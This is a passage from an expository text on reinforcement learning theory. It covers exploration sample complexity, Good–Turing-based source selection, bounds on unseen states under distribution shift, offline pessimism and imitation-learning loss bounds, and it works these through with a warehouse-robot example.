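| Jin and colleagues | H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε | 3 × 10¹³ |
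| Best known method, from 2021 | H³S²A/ε² | 8 × 10⁷ |

Jin and colleagues proved that at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes are necessary, which left a gap of a factor of H. Ridel and Cohen closed this gap in 2026 by raising the lower bound to H³S²A/ε² for environments whose transition probabilities can change from step to step. In their hardest case, the agent can wait at the start, and a reward function can make any departure time the best, so the agent must learn the transitions separately for each one. No future method can improve on the 2021 number of episodes in the worst case, except by constant or logarithmic factors.

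Learning for a single known reward function takes about H³SA/ε² episodes, or 16 million for the robot. Reward-free exploration takes an extra factor of S because an action can lead to any of S states, and an error in almost any of those probabilities would matter under some reward function. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two approaches take the same number of episodes when there are roughly as many tasks as states. For the robot, learning five tasks separately takes 80 million episodes, the same as reward-free exploration.

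An intermediate case is a list of possible reward functions fixed before exploration begins. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that the first bound for this case grew only with the logarithm of the list's length. Ridel and Cohen's method needs about H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε episodes for lists of moderate length. For the robot, the second term is 160 million, compared with about 100 trillion for the previous best method. But 160 million is still more than the 80 million episodes that cover every reward function, so the list saves no episodes at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.01, their method needs 3.2 billion episodes instead of 8 billion.

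### Using Good–Turing to decide where to sample

The methods above plan routes to particular states, but sometimes an agent can only choose among a few fixed sources of data, such as simulators or ready-made policies. Bubeck and colleagues studied how to choose among such sources to find as many different items of interest as possible. They considered electricity networks, where operators have minutes to find dangerous combinations of failures and several imperfect ways to generate candidates.

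Their algorithm, Good-UCB, draws once from each source and then always picks the source with the highest value of

singletons / nᵢ + C × √(ln(4t)/nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of draws from source i so far, t is the number of the next draw and C is a constant. The first term is the Good–Turing estimate for that source, counting only items of interest that no other source has produced. The second term is a margin for error that favours sources with few draws.

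Suppose 100 draws from one source include 10 singletons, while 10 draws from another include none. With C = 0.5, the first source's value is 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22 and the second's is 0 + 0.39 = 0.39, so the algorithm draws from the second source even though its estimated unseen mass is zero. If the second source keeps producing only repeats, the algorithm returns to the first after 21 more draws.

Bubeck and colleagues compare Good-UCB with an ideal strategy that knows the unseen mass of every source and always picks the largest. With K sources and a larger constant C of about 4.2, the expected number of items found after t draws falls short of the ideal by at most

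17√(Kt ln t) + 20√(Kt) + K + K ln(t/K).

For two sources and 10,000 draws, this bound on the shortfall exceeds 10,000, so it is useless. For a million draws, it is about 118,000, or 12% of the draws. Any reasonable strategy eventually finds everything, so the actual shortfall disappears.

If each source has the same large number of equally probable items, Good-UCB also takes almost the same time as the ideal strategy to bring the unseen mass of every source below a given level. In one example, the share of interesting items is 51.2% for the first of seven sources and halves with each further source. With 10,000 items per source, reducing the unseen mass of interesting items to 0.1 in every source takes about 28,000 draws, compared with 114,000 when sampling the sources in turn.

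These guarantees require independent draws from fixed distributions, and no two sources may share an item of interest. With trajectories, engineers can meet the first condition by resetting the robot before each episode and keeping only one randomly chosen step, but this discards most of the data. Policies that start in the same place share states, which can violate the second condition. In the two-corridor example, the engineers can avoid this problem by counting only corridor cells, not the junction, as items of interest.

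When sources overlap, even the ideal strategy can make poor choices. Suppose one source always produces item 1. A second produces item 1 or item 2, each with probability 0.4, and a third does the same with items 1 and 3. With two draws, the ideal strategy starts with the certain item and finds 1.4 distinct items on average, but drawing once from each of the other two sources finds 1.44. Good-UCB still worked reasonably well in a test with overlapping sources, where the items of interest were prime numbers. It stayed ahead of taking turns among the sources, but well behind the ideal strategy.

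Good-UCB can only choose among the sources it is given. If every available policy turns left at the junction, all its estimates of the unseen mass fall to zero while the right corridor remains unseen.

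## What training data can say about states met in testing

Suppose the warehouse robot trains while the door to the second hall is locked, until its log contains every location in the first hall. If the door stays locked and the robot keeps working in the first hall, the test unseen mass is 0. If its owner moves it to the second hall for good, the test unseen mass is 1. The training distribution is the same in both cases, so any given log is equally likely in both, and no calculation on the log can distinguish them.

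Any estimate of the test unseen mass is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two futures. An upper bound that holds for at least 95% of logs in both futures must equal 1 for at least 95% of logs, which makes it uninformative. Both results hold for any sample size, so longer training does not help.

The test unseen mass can also be 1 without a locked door. Suppose the robot could have visited the side corridor in training, but the log happens to contain no visits to it. If someone later parks the robot there, every test state is unseen. A useful bound needs an assumption about how the test distribution relates to the training distribution.

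### A limit on the total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of states. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences for the individual states. The unseen states are one such set, so

test unseen mass ≤ training unseen mass + total variation distance.

On the waxed floor, where the robot slides into the side corridor more often, the corridor's share of all steps rises from 0.01 to 0.06 and the shelf's falls from 0.19 to 0.14. The distance between the training and test distributions is therefore 0.05. If the log misses only the corridor, the test unseen mass is 0.06, which equals the limit of 0.01 + 0.05.

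Engineers can sometimes calculate a limit on the distance from what they know about the change. Suppose that the starting states stay the same and that, from every state, the old and new probabilities of the next state differ by at most ε in total variation. Two simulated robots, one following the old probabilities and one the new, can then move together and separate with probability at most ε at each step. If both stop after each recorded step with probability 1 − γ, as in the discounted visitation distribution, the chance that they separate before they stop, and therefore the distance between their distributions, is at most

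γε/(1 − γ + γε).

For ε = 0.01, this is 0.08 with γ = 0.9 but 0.50 with γ = 0.99, because small changes at each step can add up to a large one over a long run.

The total variation bound covers states that are impossible in training. If the robot will spend at most 2% of its time in the second hall and otherwise behave as before, the distance is at most 0.02. But the bound never falls below the distance, however much the robot trains. Once the corridor is in the log, the robot meets no unseen states on the waxed floor, but the bound on the test unseen mass is still 0.05. Using the bound to show that the robot meets an unseen state at most once in a million steps would require a distance of at most one in a million.

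### A limit on the density ratio

The density ratio of a state is its test probability divided by its training probability. If this ratio is at most C for every state, adding up the unseen states gives

test unseen mass ≤ C × training unseen mass.

On the waxed floor, the corridor has the largest ratio, 6. A log that misses only the corridor has a training unseen mass of 0.01, so the limit is again 0.06.

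This bound shrinks as the log grows, unlike the total variation bound. Berend and Kontorovich showed that the expected unseen mass under the training distribution is at most k/(en) for k states and n draws, so the expected unseen mass under the test distribution is at most Ck/(en). With 1,000 states and C = 6, that limit is 0.022 after 100,000 draws and 0.0022 after a million.

Engineers can keep C small by planning which policies to run in training. If the robot will later follow one of K known policies, running each in 1/K of the training episodes guarantees that C is at most K. In the two-corridor example, a log with as many right turns as left turns reduces C from 100 to 2 for a policy that always turns right. If the engineers have particular test probabilities in mind, the exploration method of Gu and colleagues can approximate the training policy that minimizes C.

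Long sequences of decisions can make C very large. If the test policy reaches a room by taking the right action 20 times in a row, and the training policy takes each of those actions with probability 1/2, the density ratio for arriving there on step 20 is 2^20, or about a million.

The density ratio is infinite for any state that is impossible in training but possible in testing. The bound then fails completely, even if the robot enters the second hall only once in a billion steps. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, suggest a repair: require the ratio to hold only for some of the states and account for the rest separately. If the remaining states have a total test probability of at most ξ, then

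test unseen mass ≤ C × training unseen mass + ξ.

With C = 1 in the first hall, ξ = 0.02 for the second hall and a training unseen mass of 0.01, the limit is 0.03. A slightly sharper version counts in ξ only the amount by which each state's test probability exceeds C times its training probability. For C = 1, ξ is then the total variation distance, so the two bounds are the two extremes of one family of bounds. Engineers can choose the C that gives the lowest limit, but they need to know something about the test distribution to calculate ξ for any C.

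### Weighting singletons by known density ratios

If the engineers know the density ratio of each state in the log, they can estimate the test unseen mass instead of only bounding it. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) describes the standard correction for covariate shift, a change in how often the inputs occur that leaves the relation between inputs and outcomes intact. Weighting each training example by its density ratio makes the average error on the training data an unbiased estimate of the average error in testing. Applying the same weights to the leave-one-out argument behind Good–Turing gives

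weighted estimate = sum of the density ratios of all singletons / n.

To see why this works, take a state with training probability p and test probability q. It appears exactly once in n training draws with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), in which case it adds (q/p)/n to the estimate. Its average contribution to the estimate is therefore q(1 − p)^(n−1), which is also its average contribution to the test unseen mass after n − 1 training draws. If every ratio q/p is 1, the formula reduces to Good–Turing.

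In the earlier sample of twenty draws, E, F and G were the singletons, and the Good–Turing estimate was 0.15. If their density ratios are 0.5, 2 and 4, the estimated unseen mass in testing is (0.5 + 2 + 4)/20, or 0.325.

Large ratios make the estimate less reliable. When the unseen mass is small, the typical error is roughly

√(sum of squared ratios of singletons + 2 × sum of squared ratios of states seen twice) / n.

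For the robot's log of 10,000 draws with 50 singletons, the Good–Turing estimate was 0.005, with a typical error of 19%. If five of the singletons have a ratio of 20 and the other ratios are close to 1, the estimate rises to 0.0145. The typical error rises to 31% because those five states account for more than two thirds of the new estimate.

Density ratios of individual states are seldom known, but engineers can compute the ratio for a whole episode if only the policy changes. The starting and transition probabilities then cancel, leaving the action probabilities of the two policies, which the engineers know. They can add up the ratios of all logged episodes that contain a state found in no other episode, then divide by the total number of episodes in the log. On average, the result equals the probability that an episode under the new policy will contain a state not seen in a log with one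 episode fewer.

Being right on average is little use here if the policies differ greatly. Suppose the robot records 100 trips under a policy that turns right 1% of the time, and will later always turn right. Each right turn in the log has a ratio of 100 and each left turn a ratio of 0. There is a 37% chance that the log contains no right turn, in which case the estimate is 0 but the next trip is certain to meet unseen states. There is also a 37% chance that it contains exactly one, in which case the estimate is 1 but the next trip will meet no unseen states. So the estimate, though unbiased, is as wrong as possible in 74% of logs.

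The weighted estimate also requires full support, which *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) defines as the training policy giving a positive probability to every action the test policy might take. Without full support, learning from weighted data can fail catastrophically, according to *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020). A state that is impossible in training never enters the log, so it is never a singleton and adds nothing to the estimate. If the robot will spend 30% of its time in the second hall, the estimate is too low by 0.30 on average, for any sample size.

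Exact ratios do reveal this gap. Their average over the draws in the log should be about 1, but it is about 0.7 if 30% of the test probability lies on states that are impossible in training. The engineers can add the missing 0.3 to their estimate, unless they obtained the ratios by a method that forces the average to be 1.

Estimating the ratios from data is difficult. *Multiply Robust Estimation for Local Distribution Shifts with Multiple Domains* (2024) quotes a guarantee for one method of doing so. Its limit on the average error includes the term η × (8 ln(2/δ)/n)^(1/4), where η is the largest ratio. With η = 6, n = 10,000 draws and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this term alone is 1.4, although the ratios average 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 380 million draws. The method also needs a sample from the test distribution, and engineers who have one can instead count how many of its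 states are unseen and apply the hold-out limits.

### Pessimism when the agent cannot collect more data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed log. That policy determines much of the agent's test distribution, so the agent can try to stay in states the log covers.

Researchers call a limit on the density ratio a concentrability coefficient. Early work required one limit to hold for every policy, but Rashidinejad and colleagues require a limit only for the best policy. Their coefficient C* is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of the best policy's probability of visiting the pair to the pair's probability in the log's distribution. Suppose a log contains 90% left turns and 10% right turns, and left is better. C* is then 1/0.9, or about 1.1, whereas a limit for every policy would have to be at least 10. According to *When Does Trajectory-Level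 Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), researchers have settled how much data model-based methods need under such weaker assumptions.

A small C* does not ensure a good choice if the agent simply picks the action with the highest average reward in the log. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions whose average rewards are 1 and 0, with random noise of standard deviation 1 added to each reward. The log contains the good action N − 1 times and the bad one once. In about 16% of large logs, the single try of the bad action gives more than the good action's average, so the agent chooses the bad action. Adding more tries of the good action leaves this error rate at about 16%.

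The remedy is to subtract a penalty from each action's estimated reward, with a larger penalty for actions that have fewer tries. Chen and colleagues use √(2 ln(4A/δ)/m) for an action with m tries, where A is the number of actions. With δ = 0.05 and N = 1,000, the penalty is 0.10 for the good action and 3.2 for the bad one. The agent would then choose the bad action only if its single reward exceeded about 4.1, which happens in about two logs in 100,000.

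For tasks with many steps, the algorithm VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds) repeatedly updates the value of every state–action pair:

value = max(reward + γ × estimated average value of the next state − penalty, 0).

If a state-action pair never occurs in the log, the penalty reduces the pair's value to 0. R-max does the opposite, giving untried actions the highest possible value so that the agent will try them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains that an offline agent cannot collect the missing data, so optimism would lead it to choose poorly supported actions and fail in deployment.

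The proof that VI-LCB works has three steps:

1. With high probability, every penalty is larger than the estimation error at that pair. The learned policy therefore earns at least as much as the algorithm calculates.
2. The calculated value falls short of the best policy's true value by at most 2/(1 − γ) times the average penalty along the best policy's own path. Penalties elsewhere do not matter.
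3. If the best policy visits a pair with probability d, the log contains about Nd/C* or more visits to it, so most penalties on the path are small. The exceptions are pairs for which d is below about C*/N, since the log may lack them altogether. The best policy takes one action in each of the S states, so there are at most S such pairs, and their total probability is at most about SC*/N.

The last quantity bounds test unseen mass. Rashidinejad and colleagues call it "missing mass" in their analysis of one-step decisions, where it is the probability of states in which the best action never appears in the log.

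Ignoring constants and logarithms, VI-LCB comes within ε of the best policy with

SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²)

independent samples. For the five-state robot with C* = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this is 10,000. The bound that Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 has (1 − γ)⁵ in place of (1 − γ)³, which gives a million. Part of the improvement comes from a penalty that depends on how much the value of the next state varies, and part from using the whole log in every update instead of splitting it. Chen and colleagues also show that no algorithm can need fewer samples in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms. VI-LCB doesn't need to know C*.

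If the log comes from an expert, C* is 1 and most of the remaining loss comes from what the log lacks. For one-step decisions in two or more states, Rashidinejad and colleagues found that the loss is about

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N.

With 100 states and 10,000 samples, this is 0.01 for C* = 1 and 0.11 for C* = 2. The S/N term is the loss from missing mass. With only one state, the chance that an expert's log lacks the best action falls exponentially with N. With several states, some can have probability about 1/N, and the log will often miss those.

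A refinement, the clipped coefficient, caps the best policy's visitation probability in C* at 1/S. Suppose a log is drawn from a distribution that covers 1,000 states equally and always shows the best action, while the best policy spends 90% of its time in one of those states. C* is 900, but the clipped coefficient is 1, and the required sample is accordingly smaller. But the clipped coefficient does not bound the test unseen mass for a particular log. If the log lacks the state the best policy favors, the training unseen mass is at least 0.001 and the test unseen mass is at least 0.9. The refinement works because a log of the required size is very unlikely to miss that state.

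An agent that also has to avoid risk may need much more data. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, value a random reward X at −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βX)], where E denotes the average. With β = 1, an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth only 0.69 instead of 5. They apply this rule at every step and prove that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with β/(1 − γ) in the worst case. For γ = 0.9 and β = 1, their lower bound is about 220 times as large as for an agent indifferent to risk.

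Pessimism protects the agent only from unseen states that its own actions can avoid. If the robot starts its day in the second hall, C* is infinite. Every action there has a calculated value of 0, so the choice among them is arbitrary. The theory also assumes that actions have the same effects in testing as in the log, which is not true on the waxed floor. Pessimism also makes the robot ignore an excellent shortcut if nobody tried it while recording the log.

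### The average over all pairs of tasks

Instead of limiting how different the test distribution can be, Mustakim and Lehnert average over all possibilities. They assume that both the training and the test distribution over n states come from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every possible set of n probabilities equally likely. One way to draw such a set is to cut a stick of length 1 at n − 1 random points and use the lengths of the n pieces. The expected test unseen mass after T training draws then follows in four steps:

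1. The training probability p of a given state has density (n − 1)(1 − p)^(n−2). The T draws all miss the state with probability (1 − p)^T. Averaging this over p gives (n − 1)/(T + n − 1).
2. The expected number of unseen states is n times as large, or n(n − 1)/(T + n − 1).
3. The test distribution is independent of the training distribution and of the sample, so each unseen state has an average test probability of 1/n.
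4. Multiplying the two gives

expected test unseen mass = (n − 1)/(T + n − 1).

For 100 states and 900 draws, an average of 9.9 states remain unseen. Each has an average test probability of 0.01, which gives 0.099.

The paper does not calculate the training unseen mass, but it follows from the same assumptions. Averaging p(1 − p)^T instead of (1 − p)^T and multiplying by n gives

expected training unseen mass = n(n − 1)/((T + n)(T + n − 1)).

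For 100 states and 900 draws, this is 0.0099, a tenth of the test value. In general, the test value is (T + n)/n times as large. States with a low training probability are more likely to be missing from the log, so the average unseen state has a training probability of 1/(T + n), here 0.001. Laplace's add-one rule gives the same probability because it assumes the same prior. A state's training probability gives no information about its test probability, so the test probability of an unseen state still averages 0.01.

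| Training draws (100 states) | Expected training unseen mass | Expected test unseen mass | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.249 | 0.497 | 2 |
| 900 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 10 |
| 9,900 | 0.000099 | 0.0099 | 100 |

Reducing the expected unseen mass to 1% takes about 900 draws for the training distribution and 9,800 for the test distribution. An agent that rarely meets new states by the end of training can therefore still meet them fairly often in testing.

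### Testing the formula's premises

The formula requires independent draws, but Mustakim and Lehnert use it for an agent that learns over T time steps. Successive steps usually carry less information than independent draws. The sticky process from the section on trajectories makes only about ten independent draws in 900 steps. Using T = 10 instead of T = 900 raises the expected test unseen mass from 0.099 to 0.91.

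The flat prior effectively excludes most realistic environments. The warehouse robot, for example, spends half its time at the dock, but with 100 states, the probability that a flat Dirichlet distribution gives some state a share of at least one half is about 2 in 10^28. The prior also gives every state a positive training probability, so it rules out halls that are locked during training.

Changing the prior can greatly change the expected test unseen mass. A Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1 instead of 1 gives more weight to distributions that concentrate on a few states, so two draws from the same distribution coincide 10% of the time rather than 2%. With 100 states and 900 draws, the expected training unseen mass falls slightly, from 0.0099 to 0.0070. The expected test unseen mass rises from 0.099 to 0.63, because training and testing now concentrate on different states.

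Training and testing are usually related. The robot works in the same building with the same dock in both, so the formula is too pessimistic. If testing follows the training distribution 80% of the time and an unrelated one 20% of the time, the expected test unseen mass is 0.8 × 0.0099 + 0.2 × 0.099, or 0.028. The relation can also put the agent at a disadvantage. In Mustakim and Lehnert's task with "warm" and "cold" signals, every test starts in a place where training never started.

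The formula gives an average over tasks, but an engineer usually has only one. If 10 of 100 states are unseen, then under the flat prior the test distribution's mass on those states has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The probability that this mass exceeds one half is about 3 in 10^18. Yet if the ten states are the second hall and someone unlocks the door, the mass can exceed one half on the first day.

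## When unseen states cost reward and when they do not

A robot that meets an unseen state may lose no reward if its default action happens to be right, or it may drive into a dead end and collect no reward for the rest of the day. The unseen mass can be the same in both cases. It gives an upper bound on the value loss, which is the expected reward of the best policy (or of an expert) minus that of the learned one, but the actual loss can be anywhere below that bound.

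### From unseen mass to lost reward

Mustakim and Lehnert derive such a limit for an agent that behaves almost perfectly in the states it has seen and arbitrarily in all others. Rewards lie between 0 and R per step, so the largest possible discounted total is V = R/(1 − γ). Let m be the unseen mass under the discounted visitation distribution. Let ε be the largest gap, in any seen state, between the learned and the best action probabilities, added up over the actions. Then

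value loss ≤ [(1 − m) × ε × (R + γV/2) + m × V] / (1 − γ).

The first term covers small errors in seen states, and the second covers unseen states, where a wrong action can reduce the agent's reward by R immediately and by γV afterwards, a total of V. The bound holds for the states visited by either the best policy or the learned policy, so engineers can use whichever m is smaller.

With ε = 0, the bound is mV/(1 − γ), which reaches V when the unseen mass m equals 1 − γ, or 1% for γ = 0.99. No agent can lose more than V, so the bound is uninformative beyond that point. If the agent stops after each step with probability 0.01, a run lasts 100 steps on average. With an unseen mass of 1%, the agent then visits an average of one unseen state per run, and one may be enough to ruin the run. Errors in seen states matter just as much. If the agent takes a wrong action on 1% of its visits to every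 seen state, ε is 0.02 and the bound exceeds V even with no unseen states.

Some environments come close to this worst case. Suppose each step brings an unseen state with probability m, regardless of earlier steps, and a wrong action there ends all reward from that step on. An agent that always acts wrongly in unseen states loses a share m/(1 − γ + γm) of V. With γ = 0.99, the loss is 9.1% for m = 0.001, where the bound is 10%, and 50% for m = 0.01, where the bound is 100%.

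The bound is much too high when unseen states come in long stretches. If the robot starts 1% of its runs in an unseen hall and stays there, the unseen mass is again 0.01, but the loss is at most 1% of V because the other 99% of runs are unaffected. For an agent that makes no errors in seen states, the loss never exceeds V times the probability that a run reaches an unseen state.

In the warehouse, suppose the best policy always drives from the dock to the shelf and back, γ is 0.9, and the log covers everything except the side corridor. Under this policy, the corridor has a discounted visitation probability of 0.015, so the loss is at most 1.5, compared with the policy's value of 3.2. The robot loses nothing if its untrained response in the corridor is to drive to the dock, but loses 0.37 if it stays in the corridor forever.

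### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, an agent receives recordings of an expert's states and actions but no rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as the expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the agent to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, warns that an agent that predicts these actions accurately can still fail in use if the recordings do not cover the states it meets.

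Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, calculated how much reward this can cost. An expert demonstrates a task N times. Each episode has H steps, each step earns between 0 and 1, and there are |S| states. The expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state at the same step, but it may act differently at different steps. A state therefore counts as unseen at step 5 unless some demonstration visited it at step 5. The argument has three steps:

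1. Where a demonstration visited the same state at the same step, the agent copies the expert's action. It therefore behaves exactly like the expert until it first reaches an unseen state.
2. For a state of probability p, the term p(1 − p)^N in the expected unseen mass is at most 4/(9N), so the sum over all states and steps is at most 4|S|H/(9N).
3. The probability that an episode reaches any unseen state is at most this sum. Such an episode loses at most H, so the expected loss is at most 4|S|H²/(9N).

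With 1,000 states, 100 steps and a million demonstrations, the summed unseen mass is at most 0.044 and the loss is at most 4.4 out of 100. Doubling the episode length would raise the limit on the loss to 17.8 out of 200, twice the share of the reward. The discounted bound of Mustakim and Lehnert has the same form. When γ = 0.99, V is 100, and an unseen mass of 0.00044 per step also limits the loss to 4.4.

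These figures are averages over datasets. The unseen mass is rarely far above its average, so the loss is at most 11.7 for at least 95% of datasets. If the expert chooses at random among several actions, the agent can copy the frequencies it observed. Even a single recorded action is drawn from the expert's distribution, so errors in seen states cancel out on average, but the proven bound on the loss rises to |S|H² ln(N)/N. In this example the bound is 138, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 100, so it no longer guarantees anything even with a million demonstrations.

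### When one mistake is final

No method can improve on the order |S|H²/N for every environment. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this using an environment with one "bad" state, which gives no reward and which the agent can never leave. In every other state, the expert's action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a random next state, while any other action leads to the bad state. All but two of the states have probability 1/(N + 1) each, so the demonstrations often miss them. One common state has the remaining probability, and the expert never visits the bad state.

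At an unseen state, the agent has no information about the expert's action and must guess. With the numbers above, the probability of being in an unseen state is about 0.00037 at each step. If there are two actions, half the guesses are wrong, and the average loss is about 0.9 out of 100. With 200-step episodes, the average loss rises to about 3.6, because there are twice as many chances to fall and each fall loses about twice as much reward.

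In this environment, an agent that practises and asks an expert for the right action in each state it visits learns no more from N episodes than it would from N recorded demonstrations. If it ignores the expert's answer, it lands in the bad state and learns nothing more until the next episode. It learns the most by following every answer, which produces an ordinary demonstration.

Knowing the transition probabilities helps because an agent that can predict where each action leads can try to get back on course after a mistake. The algorithm of Rajaraman and colleagues splits the demonstrations into two halves. It copies the expert in states that appear in the first half. In other states, it chooses actions so that the paths through those states match the paths in the second half as closely as possible. Its loss is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/N. With the constants from the proof, this bound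 is lower than the bound for plain copying only when episodes have more than 144 steps. Even with known transitions, the worst-case loss is at least of order |S|H/N, because an episode may start in an unseen state and stay there.

### Why longer episodes need not cost more

The worst case relies on an expert whose action in a given state can change from step to step. If the action depends only on the state, and the agent knows this, the leave-one-out argument for episodes gives a much lower limit. Among N + 1 demonstrations, at most |S| contain a state that none of the others contains, so a new episode reaches an unseen state with probability at most |S|/(N + 1), however long it is. In the example, this probability is at most 0.001, and the loss is at most 0.1 out of 100. If the expert's action can change with the step, there are |S|H combinations of state and step instead of |S| states,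 so the limit again has the extra factor of H.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a more general result, which also covers neural networks. The agent chooses from a fixed set of candidate policies the one that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability. With K candidates and a deterministic expert, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

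8G × ln(2K/δ) / N,

where G is the largest possible total reward in an episode. The number of steps does not appear, but the result has three conditions. The expert's policy must be among the candidates. The candidates must share their parameters across steps, since otherwise ln K grows in proportion to H. And G must stay fixed as episodes get longer. If every step can earn 1, then G equals H and the loss grows linearly with the number of steps, although its share of the total stays the same.

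The proof considers whole episodes instead of single steps. The agent and the expert produce the same episodes until they first disagree, so the probability of a disagreement is the same whichever one is acting. An episode with no disagreement loses no reward, and an episode with one loses at most G. Fitting the recorded episodes reduces the probability of a disagreement to order ln(K)/N. Older proofs count the errors at each step along the expert's path and multiply by the reward that could be lost afterwards.

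The following table compares the limits for 1,000 states, four actions, a million demonstrations and rewards of up to 1 per step.

| Premise | Loss limit, 100 steps | Loss limit, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's action can change with the step | 4.4 | 444 |
| The same, but the agent knows the transition probabilities | 5.3 | 169 |
| The action depends only on the state: theorem of Foster and colleagues, 95% confidence | 1.1 | 11 |
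| The action depends only on the state: leave-one-out argument, average over datasets | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The leave-one-out limit is lower for this small environment, but it is useless when states never recur. With a million candidate policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the theorem of Foster and colleagues limits the loss to 1.4% of G even if every state the agent meets is new. The earlier bounds assume that the agent has no information about the right action in an unseen state. In the theorem's setting, the recorded actions rule out most candidates, and those that remain specify an action in every state, including unseen ones.

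Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, with rewards scaled to keep the total constant. Longer episodes did not significantly increase the loss. In a third task, which required closing brackets in the right order, the loss did rise with length. They attribute this to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex expert, and therefore a larger set of candidates.

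The improvement has limits. When every step can earn a reward of 1, every method has a worst-case loss of at least order H/N, even if it has only two candidate policies and can consult an expert. If the expert is stochastic, the loss may shrink only as 1/√N.

### Losses without unseen states

An agent can also lose reward in states that its data cover well. Foster and colleagues show that if none of the candidate policies matches the expert, the usual measure of the mismatch brings back the dependence on episode length. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) provides experimental evidence that this matters in practice. Its agents copied experts in partially observable tasks, and the loss from behaviour cloning grew strongly with episode length. The paper suggests that the main reason copying errors accumulate may be a lack of suitable candidates, more than a lack of data.

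In robotic control, errors can accumulate much faster. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) constructs a setting in which a policy that looks only at the current state meets a standard limit on prediction error, yet its loss can grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps. If the agent instead predicts k actions at a time and fits all of them well, the loss grows at most on the order of (k + 1)^(H/k). For 20 steps, predicting five actions at a time reduces the factor from about a million to about 1,300.

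The recorded actions may also be wrong. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies experts whose feedback contains random errors. In one example, an agent closely matches the noisy feedback but differs much more from the expert's true policy, and the gap grows with the number of steps.

Mixing data from several experts can be worse than having too little data. In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) consider experts with different priorities, such as a driver who values speed and one who values safety. An agent that copies their combined recordings may drive fast in some states and cautiously in others. The researchers prove that such an agent can fall short of another policy on every objective by at least a third of the maximum reward, even with unlimited data and therefore no unseen states.

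The remedy is to pool only the states where the experts never disagreed in the recordings. Suppose ten experts each contribute 100,000 recorded states, γ is 0.99, and the experts agree in 950 of 1,000 states, which they all visit equally often. Learning from each expert separately gives a shortfall of at most 37 out of 100. Pooling the states without disagreement lowers this limit to 5.3, because one expert's recordings cover states missing from another's.

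### When asking the expert helps

DAgger, an interactive method from 2011, lets the agent act and then asks the expert what it would have done in the states the agent reached. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), its loss is of order uεH, where ε is the error rate and u is an upper bound on the reward lost through a single mistake. If a wrong turn loses only one step's reward, u is 1, and an error rate of 0.00044 over 100 steps gives a loss of about 0.044 instead of 4.4. In the environment with the bad state, a single mistake can lose the whole episode's reward, so u is as large as H and the advantage disappears.

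Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, change the way of counting as well. Earlier comparisons counted whole episodes, but an agent can ask about a single state. Their algorithm runs the current policy, picks one random state from the episode, asks the expert for the right action there and updates the policy. With K candidate policies and n answers, the loss is at most

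uH × (ln K + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a million candidates, 100 steps, u = 1 and 95% confidence, about 2,000 answers guarantee a loss of at most 1. The theorem of Foster and colleagues requires 14,000 demonstrations, or 1.4 million recorded actions, for the same guarantee. Part of this difference comes from the constants in the two proofs. Ignoring those constants, asking takes less effort than recording demonstrations if one answer takes less effort than G/u recorded actions, which is 100 here.

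The savings measured in experiments were smaller. On four simulated robots, the interactive algorithm matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half as many labelled states, though its advantage was smaller on the easier tasks. Li and Zhang also combine the two sources by first discarding every candidate that contradicts the demonstrations, then asking questions. They prove that this is never much worse than using either source alone, and give an example in which it takes much less labelling effort than either.

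An unseen state can even be useful. Foster and colleagues describe an environment with a state that reveals which of two policies the expert follows. The expert never goes there, so no demonstration contains it, and DAgger does not direct the agent to it. An agent that deliberately visits the state identifies the expert's policy after a few episodes.

### Trained agents on new levels

Researchers can use games with automatically generated levels to measure how agents behave in new states. OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 such games, in 2019. An agent trains on a fixed set of levels and then plays other levels from the same generator. Cobbe and colleagues, who built Procgen, found that agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do about as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

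The unseen mass barely changes over this range. If a generator can produce two billion equally probable levels and the state includes the level, the unseen mass is 0.99999995 after training on 100 levels and 0.999995 after training on 10,000. The agents improved because they behaved better on unseen levels, which they still met almost every time.

The walking robots in the imitation experiments are a similar case. One robot's state consists of 17 continuous measurements, so the same state almost never recurs and the unseen mass is close to 1. Mustakim and Lehnert's bound is then uninformative, but agents in these experiments still performed nearly as well as the expert.

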